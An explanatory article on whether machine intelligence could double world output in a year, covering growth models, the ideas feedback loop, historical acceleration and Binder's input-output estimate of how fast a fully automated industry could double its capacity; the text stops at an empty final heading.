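# Could machine intelligence double the world economy in a year, and can its contribution be separated from the economy's overall capacity?

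## What would it mean for machine intelligence to double the world economy in a year?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. World output has grown by an average of about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Some researchers argue that machines able to do most human work would cut the doubling time to about a year. Most economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth, and some expect only a small fraction of a point. Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is, and some of it from different ideas of what "the economy" is.

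### World output and its doubling time

Gross world product, or world output, is the value of all the final goods and services that the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation when comparing years. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a national economy. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, the flour a baker buys is not counted separately, because the price of the loaf already includes it. Our World in Data explains that adding up spending, incomes or production gives the same total, because whatever a buyer pays becomes somebody's income.

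In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projected $126.3 trillion for 2026, both at market exchange rates (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026). The World Bank's total for 2025 is almost the same, at $118.35 trillion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product for World*, 2026). But a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one, and correcting for this (at "purchasing power parity") gives $210.3 trillion.

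Dollar totals rise with prices and shift with exchange rates. Between 2024 and 2025, the IMF's total for world output at market exchange rates rose 5.9%, while real growth, which excludes price changes, was only 2.9%. The IMF's headline growth rate is a little higher because it weights countries by purchasing power. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF's October 2026 outlook put this rate at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

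If an economy grows by a fraction g in a year, its equivalent continuous growth rate is r = ln(1 + g), and its doubling time is ln 2 / r years, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Growth in a year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.030 | 23.4 years | 1.3 times |
| 19% | 0.173 | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 1,024 times |

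The 30% row is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines the term as growth at about ten times the recent pace. The 19% row corresponds to a four-year doubling, which matters because the AI researcher Paul Christiano has asked whether one would come before a one-year doubling. The last column shows that a single one-year doubling is a far weaker claim than a decade of them. Even one would add about $118 trillion of goods and services within twelve months at 2025 prices, compared with about $3 trillion in a normal year.

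Guyana shows how fast a single country can grow. According to the IMF's tables, its economy grew by 63.3% in 2022, soon after it began pumping offshore oil, and its output multiplied more than fivefold between 2019 and 2024, doubling about every two years. But Guyana is very small, and it could buy equipment from abroad and sell its oil there. The world economy has no outside suppliers or customers, so it would have to produce everything it needed to double its own output.

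### Capability, physical output and GDP

The phrase "AI will double the economy in a year" can conflate doublings of AI capability, physical output and measured world GDP. AI capability means how well AI systems perform and on how wide a range of tasks. It has no natural unit, and its growth rate depends heavily on the measure used.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a popular measure of AI capability. It records how long software tasks take a person, then finds the length of task that a given model completes half the time. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, cites a doubling of this length about every seven months, and perhaps every three months for models released after 2024. The length depends heavily on the success rate required. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, it was 2 hours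 17 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) convert the seven-month figure into systems "over three times more capable each year", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a measure of task length. They also caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world work.

Other measures grow even faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and "effective" training compute also counts the gains from better algorithms. So capability, or at least a proxy for it, already doubles well within a year.

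World output has meanwhile kept growing at 3% a year. The contrast is sharpest in the United States. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% in 2024 and again in 2025. American GDP grew by 2.8% and 2.1% in those years, on the IMF's April figures. Part of the reason is that most AI output is an intermediate good, like the baker's flour, which statisticians don't count separately when they add up final products. Korinek and McKelvey also concede that their quality adjustment rests on gains on benchmark tests, and nobody knows how closely those gains track economic value. Barak points to an earlier gap of this kind, when computer hardware improved by about 40% a year under Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, while American GDP per head went on growing at about 2%.

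AI capability can double without doubling the economy's output. Imagine a country that spends $100 million a year, half on new houses and half on nursing. Labour is its only input, and drawing up plans takes a tenth of the labour in house building. This year, AI can draw a plan that would take an architect one day, and next year it can draw one that would take two. By a measure like METR's, its capability has doubled, but the number of houses need not change, because the bricklayers are as busy as before. Now suppose the AI takes over all the planning at no charge, and all the architects become bricklayers. The country builds about 11% more houses (1 divided by 0.9), and its total output rises by less than 6%. Barak gives the general rule that automating a share x of an economy can raise output to at most 1/(1 − x) times its old level, unless AI also makes the remaining work more productive.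 Software is about 2% of the economy, so by this rule automating all of it would raise output by at most about 2%.

If the country then gets machines that lay bricks, and builds twice as many houses while nursing stays the same, GDP grows by 50% at last year's prices. If houses now sell for half as much, and statisticians value both years at the new prices, the same change in output counts as 33% growth.

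Physical output means quantities of things such as steel, electricity, machines and houses. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, forecasts growth in physical output but declines to convert it to GDP, because the prices needed for the conversion would collapse once machines make everything, including more machines. GDP can also grow while physical output stays the same, because a better telephone counts for more than a worse one even if factories make no more telephones.

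### Terms from growth theory

Economists sort what goes into production under two main heads. Labour is human work. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other made things that workers use. A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of these inputs. The most familiar one, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, and a a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. Barak takes a = 0.4. Doubling the workforce then multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because each worker has half as much equipment. Ten million "virtual employees" added to an American workforce of 160 million would raise output by about 4%. To double output with extra workers alone, an economy would need 3.2 times as many of them. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output exactly.

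The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity. Its growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. If capital grows by 3% and labour by 1%, they account for 1.8 percentage points of output growth (0.4 × 3 plus 0.6 × 1). If output grew by 3%, the other 1.2 points are counted as productivity growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and better management, as well as measurement errors, and the formula has no separate term for human or machine intelligence.

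The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input or task can replace another. In a Cobb–Douglas economy it equals one. Jones and Tonetti, economists who study how much of past growth came from automation, use a more general form in which it can take other values:

Y = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity 1/(1 − ρ)

If the elasticity is above one, the inputs are good substitutes, and adding machines can keep raising output even if the number of workers never changes. Below one, they are complements, like nails and hammers. For example, with an elasticity of one half and a = 0.4, one unit each of capital and labour produces one unit of output. With the same labour, even unlimited capital could not raise output above 1.67 units. Much of the dispute over AI depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one, and for which tasks.

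Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt a definition that requires AI to outperform 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but does not include cost. People also disagree about how close AGI is. O'Neill and colleagues report claims that it has already arrived, while Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close.

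Full automation is a stronger condition. It means that machines can do every task in production, including construction and mining, and that there are enough of them to do it. Binder argues that AGI would lead to full automation, because a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. The robots would still have to be built first.

### Who expects what

The low forecasts that Barak quotes include economist Daron Acemoglu's, in which AI adds about 0.1% a year to GDP, and Goldman Sachs's, in which it adds about 1.5%. Binder objects that estimates like Acemoglu's in effect assume AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. O'Neill and colleagues make a similar point about the whole literature, that the high forecasts assume AGI while the low ones assume gradual gains from recent models, held down by slow adoption and limited demand.

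The 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts of US growth from academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private baselines. The survey also described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and their median growth forecast if it happened was 3.5%. Even assuming very capable AI, then, their median forecast was far below the 100% growth needed to double the economy in a year. The scenario still leaves some tasks that AI doesn't do better than people. The main disagreement is over whether those tasks would limit growth that much, and forecasts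 based on AI as it is now can't settle it.

At the other end, Davidson put the probability that AI drives explosive growth this century at 10% or more. That corresponds roughly to a chance above 30% that human-level AI, able to replace people in most jobs, including research, arrives in time, and a chance above one in three that explosive growth follows if it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, though their forecast is primarily about technology and only secondarily about output. Binder uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. In a companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he allows those methods to improve and calculates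 a doubling time of four to eight months. Both figures are maximum rates for an economy that reinvests its output in growth. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, since today's economy has few robots and a shortage of the machine tools to make them.

The boldest of these forecasts concerns physical output after full automation, so it does not conflict with a forecast of 2.5% GDP growth for the United States with AI as it now stands. It remains unclear whether world output could double in a year if machines could do human work, or whether some scarce input or task that is hard to automate would prevent that. If output did double, it might also be hard to single out machine intelligence as the cause. The growth would also have depended on overall economic capacity, meaning everything that lets the world produce, from power stations and mines to skills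 and institutions, and the AI systems would themselves be a product of that capacity.

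## Why would machines that replace labour make growth so much faster?

An economy can build more machines out of what it produces, but not more workers. In standard growth theory, that is why investment alone can't keep an economy growing. If machines could do all human work, factories could produce the workforce too, and this limit would disappear. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economists' models of such an economy and conclude that automating production would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions. A one-year doubling is a much stronger claim, which also depends on how much the machines produce for what they cost and how much of that output people invest.

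### Growth with a limited workforce

The usual starting point is the Solow model. It takes the Cobb–Douglas production function, Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a), and adds a rule for how capital builds up. Each year people save and invest a share s of output, while a share d of the existing capital wears out (depreciation), so

change in K = sY − dK

Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of capital:

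growth of K = s(Y/K) − d

Here Y/K is annual output per unit of capital, which is roughly one third in rich countries. If people save a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year.

This can't last if the number of workers and their productivity stay the same. Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which makes people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use another one. With a = 0.4, doubling all capital raises output by only 32%, so output per unit of capital falls by a third. Once that ratio has fallen to 0.2, new investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. By then capital is 2.3 times its original size, but output is only about 40% higher.

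Long-run growth in the Solow model therefore comes from growth in the workforce and in productivity. If they grow at rates n and g_A, output eventually grows at n + g_A/(1 − a). If the workforce grows 1% a year and productivity 1.2%, output grows 3% a year. A higher saving rate makes the economy richer but doesn't change this long-run rate.

### Growth with a workforce that factories produce

Now suppose that machines can do every task. Extra capital no longer runs short of labour, because some of it can consist of robots and computers that do the labour. Doubling the capital doubles output, Y/K stays constant, and output grows as fast as capital:

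g = s(Y/K) − d

With the figures above, this is again 3.3% a year, or a doubling in 21 years. Full automation would let the economy keep up that pace without new workers or new ideas, but it would not by itself make growth fast. For output to double in a year, g must be 0.69, so s(Y/K) must rise from about 0.08 now to about 0.74. The table gives the result for other combinations, all with 5% depreciation.

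| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Share of output invested | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 25% | 0.03 | 21 years |
| $0.33 | 50% | 0.12 | 5.9 years |
| $0.33 | 100% | 0.28 | 2.4 years |
| $1 | 25% | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| $1 | 75% | 0.70 | 1 year |
| $3 | 25% | 0.70 | 1 year |

At today's output per unit of capital, even an economy that invested all its output would take 2.4 years to double. To double in one year, it would need more output from each dollar of capital. If a dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, people could invest three-quarters of output and still consume as much as they do now, since a quarter of the larger output equals three-quarters of today's. Computers go out of date sooner than buildings do, and faster depreciation would require more investment. If capital depreciated by 25% a year, doubling in one year would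 require s(Y/K), which is annual investment as a share of the capital stock, to be 0.94.

It is uncertain whether people would invest so much. Trammell and Korinek point out that automation would raise the return on savings, which could lead people to save either more or less. Automation would also shift income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income.

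How much automated capital would produce is partly a question about industry, and Binder's calculation from what industries buy from one another is in effect an estimate of Y/K. Another approach is to put a price on an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a model in which investment buys both ordinary capital and AI systems that each do the work of an average American worker. With no improvement in technology, output grows by more than 30% a year if

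cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They take a common estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 computing operations a second, and calculate that chips at the time could match it for about $15,000. At that cost, a dollar of capital produces about $1.50 of output a year, and saving 20% of output is enough for explosive growth. Growth in this model is proportional to the saving rate, so doubling output in a year would require saving about 46% of it.

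These figures depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, near the upper end of the estimates, an AI worker costs ten times as much, and the economy would have to save all its output to reach 30% growth. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to keep falling, halving about every two and a half years.

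Falling computer prices are central to one of the earliest such models, the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In the model, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and later they do most jobs. Wages rise at first, because computers make the remaining human work more productive, but they can later fall as fast as computer prices do. Erdil and Besiroglu report that output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence spreads and by about 40% a year afterwards, doubling about every two years. The later rate is close to the rate at which computing power improves. Hanson calls his estimates conservative, and the model leaves out any effect that a larger economy might have on the pace of research.

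Korinek and Suh (2024) study the transition to full automation using a model fitted to macroeconomic data, in which the share of tasks that machines can do rises to 100% within a limited time. According to Trammell and Korinek, wages in this model also rise and then fall, and stagnate at a low level once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh also show that an economy can behave as if it were fully automated before it is. This happens when there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people still do some of them. Each new machine then adds to the workforce, and growth follows the full-automation formula as long as the shortage lasts.

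Natural resources would still be limited. Trammell and Korinek put resources' share of income below 5% and work out what happens if machines can partly, but never wholly, replace them. With a 5% share, output in the long run grows 20 times as fast as productivity, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share of income is a third. Productivity growth of 1.2% a year would then eventually support output growth of 24% a year, and doubling output in a year would require productivity growth of about 3.5%. If machines replace resources less easily than this, resources eventually limit output. Trammell and Korinek think that point is far off, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface.

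### When output also pays for research

Better technology changes the result from steady growth to accelerating growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), consider an economy in which machines produce all goods and technology improves at a steady rate g. Output per unit of capital is then simply A, the level of technology, and output grows at

g_Y = g + sA − d

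Since A keeps rising, growth keeps rising too, but it may do so slowly. With the same starting figures as before, and A rising by 1.2% a year, growth starts at 4.5% a year and takes about 180 years to become fast enough to double the economy in a year. If A rose by 10% a year, this would take about 20 years. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether research speeds up too.

Economists describe research with an idea production function. A common form is

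g_A = c · R^λ / A^β

where g_A is the growth rate of productivity, R is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that further progress gets harder as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimate that λ/β is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep productivity growing by 1%, or nearly ninefold each time productivity doubles.

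With human researchers, population growth limits how long such an increase can go on. If machines do the research, higher output can fund more research, which raises productivity and so raises output again (the ideas feedback loop).

To find out whether the loop makes growth accelerate, write output as Y = A · K^b, where b shows how much output rises when only the machines increase. Suppose capital doubles, including the capital devoted to research. Productivity eventually rises by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25, and output by a factor of 2^(b + 0.32). If output more than doubles, there is more output for each unit of capital than before, and the next doubling is faster. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

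b + λ/β > 1

which holds, as Erdil and Besiroglu calculate, whenever b is above 0.68. With b = 0.75, for example, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 68%, but the extra research brings the total increase to 110%. So growth can accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find.

The acceleration could still take decades to matter. If b = 1 and each doubling of capital raises A by 25%, with the same saving, depreciation and initial output per unit of capital as before, the first doubling takes 21 years, the second 13 and the third 9. The first doubling to take less than a year is the eleventh, which begins after about 64 years. If a dollar of capital produced a dollar of output from the start, one-year doublings would begin after about 11 years. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because they assume that all the gains from research arrive by the end of each doubling.

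Automating research alone would do much less. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with λ/β at one third, and with people still necessary for production, long-run productivity growth would rise from a third to a half of the rate of population growth. A burst of faster progress would come first, and might help to automate production. Returns to research seem to be higher in computing than in the economy as a whole, so feedback within AI research could be stronger than in this calculation, which uses an economy-wide average.

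In theory, growth can also explode before automation is complete. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and output accelerates without limit if ideas have a strong enough effect on it. This example assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is below one, growth explodes only if every task is automated, because labour otherwise remains the scarce input. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth would accelerate only after machines had taken over the vast majority of these weak links, the tasks that limit output.

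Many of the equations give infinite output at a definite date. If one doubling takes ten years and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rises without limit but output is finite at every date. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the date can't be a forecast. As the Open Philanthropy report argues, growth models are only meant to hold within a certain range, and these equations would stop applying before output became infinite, for instance when production approached physical limits. The exponents in the idea production function are also unlikely to stay constant. If there are only so many useful technologies to find, β must eventually rise and productivity growth must end. The equations can still show whether growth would speed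 up from its present level.

Several things could limit how much AI researchers speed up growth. Some experiments may have to be done in sequence, so beyond a certain point more researchers would add nothing. Research may also need information that comes only from real production and use, so a large number of AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek add that incentives may weaken. An inventor profits only until somebody invents something better, and if that happens too quickly, the invention may not be worth funding.

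However, estimates based on human researchers may be too low for machines. As research has expanded, it has drawn in people of lower average ability, whereas developers could run many copies of the best AI system. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that λ/β is about 0.6 after adjusting for this decline in average ability.

Davidson found that a wide range of growth models typically produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour, including some that economists had built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century. In an appendix to his report, he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, while his main text puts it at 10% or more. GATE, a 2025 model from the research institute Epoch AI, also includes the effect of AI on its own development. Trammell and Korinek describe such models as partly speculative, and report that in them AI could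 take over nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid growth.

These models treat research and saving differently, but almost all of them produce fast growth because they assume that machines can replace labour wherever it matters. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be.

### Has growth sped up before?

History provides a partly separate argument. By the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%. In 2020 his colleague David Roodman fitted a single model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The fitted curve reaches infinity by 2047. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

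The theory behind this curve is an older version of the ideas feedback loop, in which more output feeds more people and more people have more ideas. Using an idea doesn't use it up, so any number of factories can share the same solar panel design, even though each needs its own workers. Doubling people, machines and ideas together therefore more than doubles output. The economist Michael Kremer found some support for the theory in five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. They ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE.

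Around 1880, the link between output and population broke in the richer countries, as people began to have fewer children even though they were better off. Growth in output per head in the leading economies has since stayed close to 2% a year. World output has doubled roughly three times since the mid-1960s, but its growth rate has fallen from about 6% a year to about half that. Estimates suggest that three doublings brought faster growth earlier in history. According to the Open Philanthropy report, models like Roodman's typically imply that growth should already be about 7%. Davidson's version starts from the actual rate of recent decades and puts explosive growth about 40 years later.

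The slowdown is good evidence against using Roodman's curve to predict a date, but weaker evidence against the feedback loop, because the theory implies slower growth once extra output no longer leads to extra people. Machines that could replace labour would restore the link, probably in a faster form. Erdil and Besiroglu note that, on this theory, long-run growth should be no faster than about the highest rate of population growth, or around 3% a year. But factories can make machines much faster than people can raise children.

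The past can be read in other ways. The figures for ancient output are very uncertain, and most research on long-run growth emphasises a single great change around the Industrial Revolution over a gradual acceleration. Growth at that time was faster than Roodman's model implies. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, history shows only that growth can jump, and gives little idea of what would make it jump again. Acceleration may instead have ended because research became much harder in the twentieth century, but Davidson looked into this and thinks the fall in birth rates is the more likely cause.

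Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, explains past growth through saving and investment. In what he calls the slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, and better technology mainly leads them to save more while the return on savings hardly changes. In the fast mode, saving is near its maximum, and better technology raises returns and growth directly. Hanson estimates that growth in consumption per head rose from about zero in 1750 to 0.8% a year in 1825, 1.3% in 1905 and 2% in 1995. Extending this trend, he expected the world to reach the fast mode in about 2150.

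He doubted that any single technology could bring it about much sooner, because it would have to improve the returns on nearly every kind of investment, including the least attractive project that still gets funded. Even free electricity would have only a small effect at first, since by his account most of the price of electricity covers transporting it. But four months later, his *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) announced an early version of his model of machines that replace labour, and reported that steady growth could easily rise tenfold or more. Almost every investment needs labour, so a machine able to do any job comes closer to meeting his condition than cheap electricity would.

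There is no sign in current economic data that such a change has begun. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for an approaching growth explosion, based on figures such as wages, productivity and capital's share of income. On American data up to 2014, the economy failed five of them, and on the other two it was changing so slowly that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the data to 2025 does not change the conclusion. They also warn that if AI took over research before production, growth could take off with very little warning in these figures.

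## How quickly could fully automated industry double its own capacity?

The growth models above treat capital as a single quantity and assume how much it produces. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), instead derived his doubling time of about a year from official American figures on what each industry buys and owns. His calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of his 2026 series, assumes no new technology except whatever replaces the workers.

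### What industries buy from one another

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other. For aluminium smelting, it includes the electricity, ore and machining that go into a given amount of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

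The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The entries are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to track tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity fairly closely.

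The capital figures are less detailed than the rest. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives each industry the average for its group. He also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private industry couldn't run without them.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. The simplest case is an economy with one industry, whose product serves as both material and machinery. For each dollar of yearly output, the industry uses up a dollars of its own product as materials and needs k dollars of machinery, and a fraction d of the machinery wears out each year. (This a has nothing to do with the weight of capital in the Cobb–Douglas function.) After paying for materials, the industry has 1 − a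 left. Replacing worn machinery takes dk of that, and the rest becomes new machinery. Dividing the new machinery by the existing stock, k, gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − d

Suppose a = 0.5, k = 0.5 and d = 0.1, and the industry produces $100 million a year. It uses $50 million of its product as materials. It owns $50 million of machinery and replaces $5 million of it each year. That leaves $45 million a year for additional machinery, so the growth rate is 0.9 a year and the industry doubles in about nine months. The formula is the same as g = s(Y/K) − d when everything is saved (s = 1), since (1 − a)/k is output per unit of capital after paying for materials.

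With several industries, growth depends on the whole supply chain. If machine makers needed $0.50 of machinery for each dollar of yearly output and nothing else, they could grow at a rate of 2 a year, ignoring wear. But if they also used $0.20 of electricity per dollar of output, and it took $4 of generating equipment to produce a dollar of electricity a year, each extra dollar of yearly machine output would require $0.50 of machinery in the factory and $0.80 in power stations, or $1.30 in total. The growth rate would fall to 1/1.3, or 0.77 a year.

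The full calculation does this for all industries at once. Let x be the list of every industry's output, and let M, R and K be tables that give the materials, replacement equipment and capital that each industry needs per dollar of output. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Mx + Rx + gKx

Output goes to materials, replacements and new capital. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about such tables, guarantees a single highest growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

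Binder treats the United States as a closed economy. This suits a question about the whole world, but it means that every input in the model is made by American methods.

### How fast the tables allow growth to be

Most plants stand idle for part of the week, so the growth rate depends on how heavily they are used. Binder considers four levels of use. "Full production" means running at capacity within existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance, and the last level has no stops. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

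| Use of equipment | Free labour | Central costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool.

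The columns differ in what it costs to replace human workers. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it hardly ever stops. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies build few of them, and Binder bases the lower price on how similar their parts are to car parts. For thinking, he uses the same central estimate of the brain's computing speed as Erdil and Besiroglu, 10^15 operations a second. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

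At these prices, making robots and running data centres together use less than 2% of the output of the fastest-growing economy, so replacing labour slows growth only slightly. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in just over two years at current levels of use. But estimates of the brain's computing speed vary by a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase covers only part of the uncertainty.

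Economy-wide averages gave a doubling time of 2.4 years even with all output invested. Binder's faster rate comes from a different mix of industries. Houses, shops and most offices are a large part of today's capital, but they don't help to build factories. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The economy that doubles each year is therefore one of mines, steelworks and machine shops, and bears little resemblance to today's.

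Other rich countries have similar rates. Using less detailed tables for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and assuming that labour is free and equipment is used as it is now, Binder finds rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average, which excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their capital figures are unreliable, is 0.54, the same as for the United States on these tables. The similarity makes it unlikely that the US result is a quirk of American statistics, although all these countries use broadly similar industrial methods. Binder relied heavily on AI models for the appendices, which contain the comparison between countries and much of the work on resources, and he describes them as less polished than the main text.

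### Delays, minerals, energy and consumption

A half-built factory produces nothing, and waiting costs more when everything else is growing fast. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the rest of the economy more than doubles during a two-year construction project. In a simplified version of the problem, if r is the growth rate without delays and new capital takes T years to come into use, the actual rate g solves

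g = r · e^(−gT)

With r = 0.79 and a delay of six months, g is about 0.59. Binder's full model gives almost the same figure, 0.58, when both buildings and equipment take half a year. With a two-year delay, the simple formula gives 0.37, a doubling time of nearly two years.

The average delay between using materials and starting production is shorter than the construction time, because builders use materials throughout the project. If a factory takes six months to build, the average delay is about three months. Most factories take one or two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could match or beat this. His combined estimate assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

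Faster growth would also exhaust the best ores sooner. When an ore's metal content halves, miners must dig up and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. The most important case is copper, whose average mined ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as has ever been mined. Binder estimates that this would raise the capital needed per tonne of copper by 40%, and that an economy ten times today's size would need 3.3 times as much per tonne as today. At that point, ore grades would approach the level below which copper atoms lie scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

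Doubling the capital that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need lowers the growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.786, because these mines are a small part of the economy. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that scarcer minerals would together lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

Energy is a harder limit. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would need more than remains. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning so much of them would badly damage the climate. An economy that ran entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at a rate of 0.37 a year at 2023 costs, or 0.45 at the costs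 projected for 2030. With nuclear power at 2030 costs, the rate would be 0.50. Four hours of storage wouldn't last a winter night, so a reliable solar grid would probably slow growth further.

The next table shows how the central growth rate falls as Binder adds each of these effects to the ones before.

| Effect added | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and compute | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) |
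| Doubled capital costs in mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 (0.99 years) | 1.20 (0.58 years) |
| Construction delays | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.73 years) |
| Part of output consumed | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

The second row is meant to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but its 0.70 is well above the 0.45 or 0.50 that Binder finds for a fully electrified economy. Starting from 0.45, the simple formula with the same delays gives growth of about 0.40 a year. At that rate, capacity would take 1.7 years to double even if people consumed nothing, and about three and a half years if they consumed half of output. One-year doublings therefore depend on continued use of fossil fuels, cheaper clean energy or better production methods.

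How much people would consume is the least certain part. In his later article, Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double both its size and its supply of consumer goods every 20 months. He thinks competition would push owners to reinvest more than half. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

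### Starting from today's economy

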